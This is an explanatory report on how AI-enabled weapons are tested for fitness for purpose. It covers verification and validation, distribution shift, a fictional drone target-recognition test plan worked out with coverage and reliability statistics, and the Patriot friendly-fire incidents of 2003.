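# Testing whether AI-enabled weapons are fit for their purpose

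## What fitness for purpose means for an AI-enabled weapon

An AI-enabled weapon uses machine-learned software to help find, identify, track or engage targets, or to help steer. Developers make such software by running a procedure that adjusts a large mathematical function until it gives the right answers on many examples, rather than by writing the rules by hand. A drone that keeps its camera on a truck the pilot has selected may work this way, and so may a missile seeker that distinguishes warships from ferries. Many of these weapons are not autonomous. Under US policy, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on, and much of the learned software in weapons has a more limited role.

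A weapon is fit for purpose when it performs a stated task adequately, in a stated environment, with stated users and within stated limits on error. It passes a test when it reaches a required score under the test's conditions. Passing is evidence of fitness only to the extent that the test resembled the task, which is hard to judge for software trained on data.

Suppose an army buys a gun turret to protect supply depots from small drones. A camera feeds a neural network, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a drone, and a guard decides whether to fire. The contract requires the network to recognise a quadcopter at 600 metres, in clear daylight, in 95 of every 100 approaches. On the manufacturer's range, it recognises 97. The army then puts the turret beside an estuary, where gulls come in at dusk and the unit's own reconnaissance drones cross the sky all day. The contract doesn't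 mention dusk, birds or friendly drones, so the turret has passed its test, but nobody yet knows whether it can protect the depot. In discussing how the Pentagon should choose its metrics, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025).

### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

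Engineers use the term test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for gathering and judging evidence about a system's behaviour. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study of the Department of the Air Force (DAF), distinguishes testing from evaluation. Testing is the collection of data, such as the number of approaches, their range and the boxes shown on the screen. Evaluation is the later analysis, which compares what happened with what was expected to inform someone else's decision.

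Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The turret's trial on the manufacturer's range was verification, while a fortnight at the estuary with the depot's own guards would be validation. A system can pass either check and fail the other. For example, a turret that recognises drones only at 550 metres fails verification but might still protect the depot well.

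"Validation" has another meaning in machine learning. Developers use validation data, which are examples from the same population as the training data, to check how training is going and adjust its settings. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) uses the term in this sense. A contractor may therefore report an excellent validation score without having validated the weapon in the sense that matters to the guards.

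*Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance that the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) last updated in January 2026, defines test and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave. Its uses include assuring that systems are "safe and fit for purpose". These are separate requirements, since a turret that never fires can be safe without being fit for purpose. The MOD also wants evidence about performance under operationally representative conditions, but it acknowledges in the same guidance that realistic live testing of its more capable and adaptive systems within the UK is neither practical nor affordable.

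### What a purpose must state

Calling an AI-enabled weapon "fit" means nothing until someone has stated its purpose. A usable statement of purpose covers the task, the environment, the users and the errors they can tolerate.

A tester needs a task as specific as "mark any quadcopter that comes within 600 metres, early enough for a guard to fire before it is overhead", because "protect the depot" is too vague to test. For learned systems, the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a committee that advises the US defence secretary, adds that the requirements must state clearly which decisions the machine may make. In the turret, the network marks the quadcopter and the guard fires. If the army later lets the network fire as well, the task changes even though the software stays the same, and the old evidence covers only part of the new task.

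The environment includes terrain, weather, the adversary, civilians, friendly forces and communications. The adversary is particularly difficult to account for because it changes. According to the Defense Science Board, a programme fixes its requirements early, based on projected enemy capabilities, and the final operational tests may come years later. By then, the weapon can meet every requirement but be unsuited to the adversary it would face.

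A weapon's performance depends partly on its users. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that people can either over-trust automation or reject its advice, depending on how the system presents itself and what feedback they get. A guard who has watched the turret put boxes around forty gulls in one evening may well ignore the next box. An engineer from the manufacturer, who knows how the network tends to behave, probably would not, so a trial with engineers at the screen does not measure how well the weapon works with guards.

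Deciding which errors to tolerate is the part that programmes most easily leave to the contractor. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms will tend to rise, possibly until troops cannot use the detector. Even if both kinds of error are scored, developers may not weight them as commanders would. The guidebook states that developers generally cannot work out the acceptable limits for themselves. A single accuracy figure also combines errors with very different consequences. For the turret, missing a drone might mean losing a fuel store and firing at a friendly drone means losing a drone,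 but firing at a low helicopter could kill its crew.

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) has similar requirements for air safety, which does not involve targeting. Applicants must define performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate that the component meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk if it fails.

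All this has to happen early, because the purpose determines which examples the developers collect and what they train the model to get right. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to ask whether enough relevant data exist for the intended mission before a programme compares the weapons it might buy. If nobody has footage of gulls over an estuary at dusk, discovering this after the contract is signed costs far more than discovering it before.

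### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place during design to find faults and check technical requirements, so it corresponds roughly to verification. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the weapon in realistic conditions to see whether it helps them do the mission. This corresponds roughly to validation. US law defines operational testing as a field test that determines whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users".

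In the United States, different organisations carry out developmental and operational testing. According to the Defense Science Board in August 2024, the military services' test centres do the developmental testing, working closely with the office that is buying the weapon. Separate organisations within each service do the operational testing, under the guidance of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post that dates from 1983 and exists partly to give the defence secretary an independent judgement. Independence matters because an office that has spent years on a turret knows which conditions suit it and could favour them in a test.

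Aircraft traditionally went through developmental testing and then operational testing, and a design that failed either one went back to the engineers. The National Academies say this process worked well for most Air Force weapons for about seventy years but does not work for AI. Learned models need retraining as conditions change, and each retraining alters the model that the testers examined. If the turret's developers retrain it on a thousand pictures of gulls, they may stop the false alarms but miss some of the small grey drones that the old version caught. Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests as well as run the new ones, and there is no final test.

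A good result for the model alone also does not carry over to the weapon. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), divides testing into four levels. Testers examine the model, then the model inside its system, then the system with its human users, and finally the whole on representative missions against realistic adversaries. The turret's score of 97 out of 100 belongs to one of the first two levels.

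### Why learned software is harder to test

In ordinary software, programmers write the decision rules, and a tester who doubts a rule can read it. A learned model's rules come from patterns in its training data and are stored as numbers, of which a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions. Few of those numbers have a meaning that a person could state, so a tester cannot find the turret's rule for gulls by reading its network.

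Developers also have no specification that lists every input. They use machine learning to recognise drones because no one can write down, pixel by pixel, what a drone looks like from every angle in every light.

The Military Aviation Authority accepts that testing in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible for both AI and complex conventional systems. It singles out low-level requirements and their verification as the difference. With conventional code, engineers break a requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to a few lines of code that they can check. Those checks give them grounds for confidence about conditions they never tested. A neural network's individual parameters don't correspond to small requirements, so engineers mostly can't verify it this way and have to rely more on testing.

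Testers usually measure a weapon's performance under a range of conditions and interpolate between them. If a howitzer performs well at 10 kilometres and at 12, they can infer that it will perform well at 11. This assumes that performance varies continuously and that testers can estimate a limit on the interpolation error. These assumptions do not always hold for learned models. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, very small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs, which engineers call brittleness, so the usual methods tend to overstate how predictable a model is and to miss its worst behaviour. The turret might recognise a drone at 400 metres and at 600, but lose it at 500 against the bright edge of a cloud. Brittleness also makes tests hard to repeat, because the lighting always differs slightly between them.

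The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Conventional test designs can still measure the average. To find the worst case, testers search for failures, using the result of each trial to choose the next. Software can automate that search, but the guidebook notes that the existing tools all assume testers have an accredited simulation. The search will miss failures caused by anything the simulation omits, such as gulls in the estuary.

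### The operating envelope and distribution shift

A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which there is evidence that it performs adequately. For an aircraft, it might be a range of altitudes and speeds, with limits on the weather. *JSP815 Element 7* (2026), part of the UK's defence safety rules, treats the proposed envelope as a matter for the concept and design stages and for the safety case, the documented argument that equipment is safe.

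With physical systems, behaviour inside the envelope mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where the exceptions lie. They know from physics to expect abrupt changes near Mach 1, and from human factors research that two-way voice communication deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, no theory predicts where such changes will occur in most learned models, and regions of unacceptable performance can be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of lying at its edges. An envelope for the turret, such as "daylight, up to 600 metres, no rain", therefore shows where it has been tested, but gives much weaker assurance that it will perform acceptably everywhere inside.

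Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. Browne and Bailey give the example of a vision model that learned mostly from desert terrain and struggles in jungle. The guidebook calls training and test data representative when they match the mission environment in both their distribution (how often each kind of input occurs) and their correlations. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the turret's training pictures show plenty of drones and birds, but nearly all the drones are against blue sky and nearly all the birds against grey. A network could score well on such pictures by relying on the colour of the sky. It would then mistake drones for birds on overcast days at the estuary, even though the data included every kind of object found there.

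Developers normally check a model on examples held back from training. If those examples came from the same collection as the training data, they share its gaps, so the check will not reveal a shift. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing therefore calls for an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike those in training.

The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. An enemy has good reason to create such conditions, for instance by painting drones to resemble gulls. It is uncertain how large the shift will be and whether anyone will notice it. The Defense Science Board wants AI systems to include, as far as possible, a detector that warns operators when inputs fall outside what the system learned from, and this detector would also need testing.

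### Technology readiness levels

Defence ministries and space agencies have long rated new technology by technology readiness level, or TRL. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, which can be a high-fidelity laboratory, and at level 7 it has worked in an operational environment. At level 9, the actual system has proved successful in an operational environment. Officials use the level to judge whether a technology is mature enough for a full programme.

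Browne and Bailey argue that the scale is misleading for AI, because a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. They say the scale suits hardware, which tends to fail in predictable and repeatable ways. A gearbox that survives a summer in one desert will very likely survive in the next, but a network that works at one depot has only been shown to work with that depot's light, birds and traffic. The level records that the network worked but not the conditions it worked in. The scale also does not explicitly account for the quality of the training data or whether users trust the system sensibly. And it treats readiness as something that only increases, whereas a model that was ready when it entered service can stop being ready as its surroundings change or its developers retrain it.

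The official US guidance for level 6 does tell assessors to ask how the test environment differed from the operational one, and who ran the tests. A careful assessor who asked these questions would have caught the problem with the turret. But the answers stay in the assessment file, and people who later rely on the rating see only the number. Browne and Bailey propose that programmes instead pass five separate gates: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Some of these are easier to measure than others. Browne and Bailey concede that alignment is partly a normative judgement, so somebody would still have to decide how much of it is enough.

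## A worked example: from a stated purpose to a test plan

Suppose an army wants software for its reconnaissance drones that recognises one class of armoured vehicle from the air, an enemy's tracked troop carrier. The army, the carrier and all the test results in this example are fictional, but the arithmetic would work the same way in a real programme. The army's staff write down the purpose in five lines:

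- Task: mark the troop carrier, and no other vehicle, on the screen of an operator who decides what to do about it.
- Region: a river plain with farms, villages and small woods.
- Season: October and November, when about one carrier in ten will be standing on snow.
- Other objects: tractors, lorries, cars and the army's own armoured vehicles.
- Tolerated errors: the software may miss 1 carrier in 10. It may wrongly mark 2 in 100 of the other objects, but only 1 in 100 of the army's own armoured vehicles.

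Every line determines part of the tests. One line also lacks a number the testers will need, and nobody notices the omission until they work out what the operator will see.

### Listing the conditions

The testers first list what could change the images the software receives. The region and season suggest the ground cover and the light. The drone unit's usual flights determine the height and the camera angle. Carriers may stand in the open or be hidden under trees or nets, and other vehicles may be parked beside them. The testers choose three levels for each of these six factors.

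Six factors at three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. At six flights a day, trying each combination once would take four months, so the testing would run past the end of November.

Pairwise coverage requires far fewer runs. The testers choose runs so that every level of every factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Snow must appear with dusk, with nets and with a height of 1,500 metres, but these pairs can be spread over different runs. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 9 combinations of levels, so the plan must cover 135 combinations. Each run covers 15 of them. If no run repeated a combination from an earlier run, nine runs would be enough.

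Nine runs turn out to be too few. Mathematicians call such a plan a covering array, and Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, give a table of the smallest possible sizes. With three levels per factor, nine runs can handle four factors, five factors need 11 runs, and six need 12. This is a 12-run plan for the drone software, with a troop carrier present in every run:

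| Run | Ground | Light | Height | Camera angle | Concealment | Parked nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | Midday | 500 m | Overhead | Open | Farm vehicles |
| 2 | Bare soil | Low sun | 1,000 m | Overhead | Trees | Nothing |
| 3 | Snow | Dusk | 1,500 m | Steep | Open | Nothing |
| 4 | Grass | Low sun | 1,500 m | Steep | Trees | Friendly armour |
| 5 | Bare soil | Dusk | 500 m | Steep | Net | Farm vehicles |
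| 6 | Snow | Midday | 1,000 m | Shallow | Trees | Farm vehicles |
| 7 | Snow | Low sun | 500 m | Shallow | Net | Nothing |
| 8 | Grass | Dusk | 1,000 m | Shallow | Open | Friendly armour |
| 9 | Bare soil | Midday | 1,500 m | Overhead | Net | Friendly armour |
| 10 | Snow | Dusk | 500 m | Overhead | Trees | Friendly armour |
| 11 | Grass | Midday | 1,000 m | Steep | Net | Nothing |
| 12 | Bare soil | Low sun | 1,500 m | Shallow | Open | Farm vehicles |

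A reader can check this by picking any two entries from different columns and finding a run that contains both. For example, snow and a net appear together in run 7, and dusk and friendly armour appear together in runs 8 and 10.

Changing one factor at a time from a single easy set of conditions would take 13 runs, one more than the pairwise plan, and would cover only 75 of the 135 combinations. It would miss a fault that appears only when two difficult conditions coincide, such as low sun casting the shadows of branches across the carrier.

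Planners normally take these arrays from published tables or generate them with software, because finding the smallest one is hard. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the smallest size is generally unknown except when the plan covers pairs and every factor has two levels. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) settled five open cases with the help of a computation that ran for almost 512 days. A test team doesn't need the smallest array, since a plan with 14 runs would cover the same required combinations with two more flights.

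The 12 pairwise runs include at most 240 of the 540 possible combinations of three levels, and no run has a carrier under a net in snow at dusk. Hiess and Kampel report from earlier work that covering every three-way combination takes 33 runs. They also cite analyses of failure reports in which most software failures came from combinations of at most four to six inputs. This is a reason to test beyond pairs when the budget allows, even for conventional software.

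It is unclear how far those analyses apply to learned models. In conventional software, a fault triggered by a combination of two settings will usually appear every time they are combined. A learned model can be brittle, so the software might pass run 7 with the carrier facing north and fail it with the carrier facing west. The plan also covers only the factors that somebody thought of. If exhaust smoke causes errors in the software, none of these runs is designed to reveal them.

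Above all, the 12 runs cannot show how often the software fails. Software that fails 22% of the time would still recognise the carrier in all 12 runs about one time in 20, so a perfect score is compatible with a poor recogniser. The runs also include too much snow to estimate a failure rate. A third of them are in snow, because each level has to be paired with every level of the other factors, but only one carrier in ten is expected to be on snow under the stated purpose. These runs are good for finding faults, but the testers need separate trials to estimate a rate.

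### Weighting accuracy by expected use

For these trials, the team flies 200 passes over carriers on clear ground and 100 over carriers in snow. The software recognises the carrier on 190 of the clear-ground passes (95%) and 30 of the snow passes (30%). These numbers are fictional, but real target-recognition software has also lost accuracy in the field.

The simplest summary would be 220 out of 300, or 73%. But that figure describes the team's flying schedule as much as the software. With 250 passes on clear ground and 50 in snow, the same software would probably have scored about 84%. To get a figure that applies to the purpose, the testers weight each condition by how often the software will meet it:

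p = sum of (w_k × a_k)

Here a_k is the accuracy in condition k, and w_k is the share of carriers the drones will meet in that condition, with the shares adding up to 1. For October and November, this gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, or 88.5%. The staff tolerate one miss in ten, so the software falls just short. If eight carriers in ten were standing on snow, the same software and flights would give 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43, or 43%.

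The result depends heavily on the share of carriers that the drones will meet on snow, which no test of the software can measure. Each ten-percentage-point rise in that share lowers the overall accuracy by 6.5 points, and the software meets the 90% requirement only if the share is below about 8%. The staff can use weather records to find how many days have snow, but the share of carriers met on snow could be quite different. Armoured units may prefer frozen ground to mud, for instance, and drones may stay grounded in a snowstorm.

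The accuracies are also estimates. For a weighted average like this one, statisticians calculate the variance (a measure of how much the result would vary if the team repeated the trials) as:

variance of p = sum of (w_k² × a_k × (1 − a_k) / n_k)

where n_k is the number of trials in condition k. With these 300 passes, the approximate 95% margin is 3 percentage points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 86% and 91%. The testers can't yet tell whether the software meets the requirement. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clear-ground passes, because clear ground carries nine-tenths of the weight, so the best use of any extra flying time is mostly there.

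An average can also hide poor performance in one condition. If the developers raised the accuracy in snow from 30% to 45%, the weighted average would reach exactly 90%, and the software would meet the requirement while still missing more than half the carriers on snow. The Department of Defense guidebook advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. The staff can add a minimum accuracy for every condition or tell operators not to rely on the software when there is snow on the ground.

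They have another reason to care about the worst condition. The formula assumes that the weights depend only on the weather, but the enemy has some control over them. If its commanders learn that the drones overlook carriers on snow, they will move when it snows and park on snow when they stop. The weight then shifts towards the condition with the lowest accuracy, and the overall figure falls towards 30%. The mix of conditions expected before the war is a reasonable starting point, but the lowest a_k may be a better forecast against an enemy who adapts.

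### Counting the trials

The strictest requirement in the stated purpose is that the software wrongly mark no more than 1 in 100 of the army's own armoured vehicles. The testers plan to check this by flying over friendly vehicles repeatedly, and they want to know how many passes without a mistake would be convincing evidence that the software meets the requirement.

Let R be the required reliability, here 0.99. If the software's true reliability were exactly R, its chance of getting through n independent passes without a mistake would be R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. The testers choose n so that this chance is no more than 5%. If the software then makes no mistakes, either it is at least as reliable as R or something has happened that had at most a 1 in 20 chance. Engineers call this 95% confidence and write it as C = 0.95. Solving for n gives:

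n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 99% reliability, the answer is 299 passes. For 99.9%, it is 2,995, the same figure that appears in the documentation for reliability, a Python library for this kind of engineering. As a rule of thumb, the testers need three divided by the tolerated error rate, so making a requirement ten times stricter makes the test ten times longer.

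Reliability engineers call this success testing, and they also use the formula in reverse to judge other people's results. In an example from Schenkelberg (2015), a supplier has tested 22 samples without a failure, which demonstrates a reliability of only about 87% at 95% confidence.

A test that allows no failures will often reject good software as well as bad. If the drone software wrongly marked 1 friendly vehicle in 200, half the rate the staff allow, it would still fail the 299-pass test more than three times in four. The testers can allow one mistake, but they then need 473 passes to make the same claim. They must decide this before they start. If they plan 299 passes, see a mistake on pass 280 and then extend the test to 473, the calculation no longer holds.

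Nor does it hold unless the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells the testers nothing about the next. Drone video makes this easy to get wrong. Suppose the team makes 13 flights and takes 23 images from each, which gives 299 images. Images from one flight show the same vehicle in the same field under the same cloud, so if the software gets one right, it will probably get the others right too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by

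1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of images from each flight and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.5, the divisor is 12, and the 299 images are worth about 25 independent trials. With no mistakes, that supports a claim of roughly 89% reliability instead of 99%.

The formula also holds only if the trials represent the intended environment. A thousand clean passes over a grassy training area in July would be weak evidence of how the system performs over snow. For this purpose, about 30 of the 299 passes should be over snow, and the light, heights and camera angles should vary as they will in use. Simulated passes would be far cheaper, but they are evidence about the real plain only to the extent that someone has checked the simulation against real flights.

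These calculations can lead the army to change the purpose itself. At 20 passes a day, 299 passes take about two weeks and 2,995 take five months. If a general asks for a limit of 1 in 1,000 on wrongly marked friendly vehicles, the requirement is clear, but the army cannot test it with live flights before the season ends. For such cases, the Department of Defense guidebook asks testers to check both that a requirement is testable in principle and that they could build a viable test programme around it. The general then has to accept the weaker claim, pay for a longer campaign or find some protection other than the software, such as radio beacons on friendly vehicles.

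### How many of the alerts are right

Suppose the developers improve the software until it detects 90% of carriers and wrongly marks 2% of other objects, the most false alarms the staff's stated purpose allows. An operator looking at a marked vehicle wants to know how likely it is to be a carrier, but can't work that out from these two rates alone.

The proportion of alerts that are right depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the software examines. Developers often test on collections in which about half the pictures show a target, to get plenty of examples of both kinds. Among 1,000 such pictures, the software marks 450 of the 500 carriers and 10 of the 500 other objects, so about 98% of its 460 alerts are right.

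On the river plain, carriers are much rarer. If 10 objects in every 1,000 are carriers, the software marks 9 of them. It also marks 2% of the remaining 990, which is about 20 tractors, lorries and friendly vehicles. The operator gets about 29 alerts, and only 31% of them are right. This share is low because there are now 99 other objects for every carrier, even though the software distinguishes carriers from tractors as well as it did before.

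In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then:

share of alerts that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

This calculation depends on how common the other objects on the plain are. The staff listed those objects in the purpose but left out that number, so the testers could not tell whether a 2% false-alarm rate was acceptable. If the staff now decide that at least half the alerts must be right, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.9%. If they want nine alerts in ten to be right, it has to fall to about 0.1%, and the testers would need nearly 3,000 trials on other objects without a false alarm to confirm that.

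The developers can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the software's threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more carriers. The army could instead change how it uses the software. For example, a radar could first pick out the places where armoured units seem to be moving, and the drones could search only there. If one object in ten in those places is a carrier, and the software's error rates stay the same, 83% of the alerts would be right. The guidebook recommends using test results to inform the concept of employment (the plan for how troops will use a system) as well as the design.

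### From the model to the mission

Most of these calculations concern the software alone, but the army will use it with an operator. Suppose the operator correctly rejects nine false alarms in ten but also rejects one real carrier in ten. At the original base rate, about 8 real carriers and 2 false alarms get past the operator, so 80% of what the unit reports is right instead of 31%. But the software finds 90% of the carriers and the operator accepts 90% of those, so together they find only 81%. The unit therefore misses nearly one carrier in five, which exceeds the limit of one in ten even though the software alone meets it.

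The weighting, the trial count and the share of correct alerts apply mainly to testing the model by itself, the first of the CDAO's four levels of testing. Measuring the operator's effect requires real operators who see alerts at the rate they will in service. If half the objects in a trial are carriers, operators learn that the software is nearly always right and start accepting everything it marks. On the plain, where two alerts in three are wrong, they may well start rejecting everything it marks.

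Representative missions, the last of the four levels, also cover the opposing side's actions, which the factor list left out. The opposing side can build decoys, hide carriers in barns or drive them in a column of lorries, and keep changing its methods during the exercise. But mission-level exercises are expensive, and an army might manage only ten in a season. Even if all ten succeed, they demonstrate only that reliability is at least about 74%, at 95% confidence.

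The army therefore cannot get precision and realism from the same test. Hundreds of passes over parked vehicles give a precise figure for somewhat artificial conditions, while a few exercises give a rough figure for conditions much closer to war. A sensible plan uses each to check the other. If the software recognised 90% of carriers in the passes and 50% in the exercises, the testers would know that the passes had left out something important, although there were too few exercises to measure how much it mattered.

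### Changing one line

Suppose the war continues, and the army wants to use the same software in January and February. Only the line about the season changes in the stated purpose, and eight in ten carriers will now be standing on snow. The CDAO asks programmes whether they have ways to refine their models as evaluation results arrive and mission needs evolve. The army first has to find out which of its old results still apply.

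The accuracy figures for each condition are still largely valid, because the software is the same and a carrier on snow in November looks much like one on snow in January, but the weights have to change. With the new weights, the expected accuracy falls from 88.5% to 43%. The margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to 7, because most of the weight is now on the 100 passes in snow. The true figure is probably between 36% and 50%, far below the required 90%, so the testers can reject the software for winter use without flying again. If the software had done well in snow, they would have needed more flights before accepting it.

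Even the 95% figure for clear ground may be too optimistic for winter, because it is an average over the light in October and November. The midday sun is lower in January, which could make carriers harder to recognise on the same ground.

Suppose the enemy paints its carriers white in winter. Most of the pairwise plan is still usable, and the testers can measure how much is missing. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of the possible combinations, even if nobody designed it as a covering array, so a programme can count what its old tests cover. White paint becomes a fourth level of concealment and adds 15 pairs, which makes 150 in all. The old runs cover 135 of them, or 90%, and three more runs will cover the rest. But the 90% figure is misleading, because the old runs include no pictures of white carriers, and in January most carriers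 may be white.

The evidence about friendly vehicles is now much weaker. The software made no mistakes in 299 passes, but the team chose those passes to match the autumn mix, with 30 over snow and 269 over clear ground. Thirty clean passes demonstrate only about 90% reliability in snow, well short of 99%. To match the winter mix, 239 of the 299 passes should be over snow. The team can reuse its 30 snow passes and 60 of those over clear ground, so it needs to fly 209 more over snow.

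The share of correct alerts changes too, although nobody changed the line about other objects. Farmers keep their tractors in sheds in January, so the drones may meet fewer other objects. If they now meet 10 carriers among 500 objects instead of 1,000, and the error rates stay the same, 48% of the alerts are right. The error rates will almost certainly change, however, because the detection rate will fall in snow and the testers measured the 2% false-alarm rate on autumn traffic. They don't yet know how the software will classify a car under 20 centimetres of snow.

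The developers should probably retrain the software on winter pictures, given its 30% accuracy in snow, but the testers would then have to repeat the clear-ground passes as well. The developers would also have to retrain it if the army changed the first line of the purpose, for example to finding rocket launchers instead of troop carriers. The testers could still use the factor list and the 12-run plan, but they would have to collect all the results again.

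## The Patriot air-defence system in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft. In 2003 it did not use machine learning; engineers had written the rules its computer used to classify objects in the sky. During the invasion of Iraq that spring, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The inquiries that followed give an unusually detailed account of an automated weapon operating outside the conditions its designers had assumed.

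### How Patriot classified and engaged objects

The computer classified each object on the radar by its flight profile and other characteristics, such as whether it replied to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The battery sends this query as a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. If an object flew like a missile and did not reply, the computer could label it a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. Because an anti-radiation missile threatens the battery itself, the rules of engagement allowed crews to fire at one in self-defence.

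In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot in automatic mode therefore fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, even though it does not use machine learning.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, traces the origin of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that they had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft, where the computer is more likely to confuse one object with another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use automatic mode.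 But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step, and the Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode.

That war had also shown how an assumption about users can make a weapon fail. A Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

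### The three incidents

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. Their equipment queried the object and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator. An RAF board of inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The MOD summarised the board's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

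Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back from a mission. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders in some units wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference caused the computer to display a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.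 The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found White's aircraft.

US Central Command, which ran the war, instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found violations of the standard launch procedures, but that the public summary gave no details. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Much of the evidence is classified, so outsiders can't determine how much the soldiers were to blame.

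### Separating the causes

Engineers had based Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world. This made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The computer had applied its rules correctly, so verification would not have revealed the fault. Broad criteria may have been reasonable for a battery facing an unknown enemy, since missing a real anti-radiation missile could kill the crew, but they were a poor choice against Iraq, in airspace where friendly aircraft were landing.

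A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) made a similar criticism of the whole system. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. A crew would need both under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

With about 60 Patriot fire units in the region, the task force estimated that there were millions of occasions when a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft. Two fatal errors in millions of observations is a tiny error rate. But US units made only 11 engagements in the war (Hawley 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*), so those two errors were 18% of engagements. This is the same base-rate effect that made most alerts on the river plain false.

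The sky was crowded, but Iraq flew almost no aircraft, so "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British", as Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, said in *Patriot Plane Postmortem* (2003). That should have made friendly aircraft easier to identify, but it was little help to a crew whose computer had labelled an aircraft as a missile.

The identification equipment failed too. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had tested its encrypted code before the engines started and found it working, but the board of inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted system had performed very poorly throughout the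 war. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem, which had also occurred in many training exercises.

The crew might have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider view of the airspace. But their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board of inquiry thought this might also explain the missing codes. Even fully equipped units had less information than planners tended to assume. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot, radar aircraft and warships had no links for combining their tracks into one picture.

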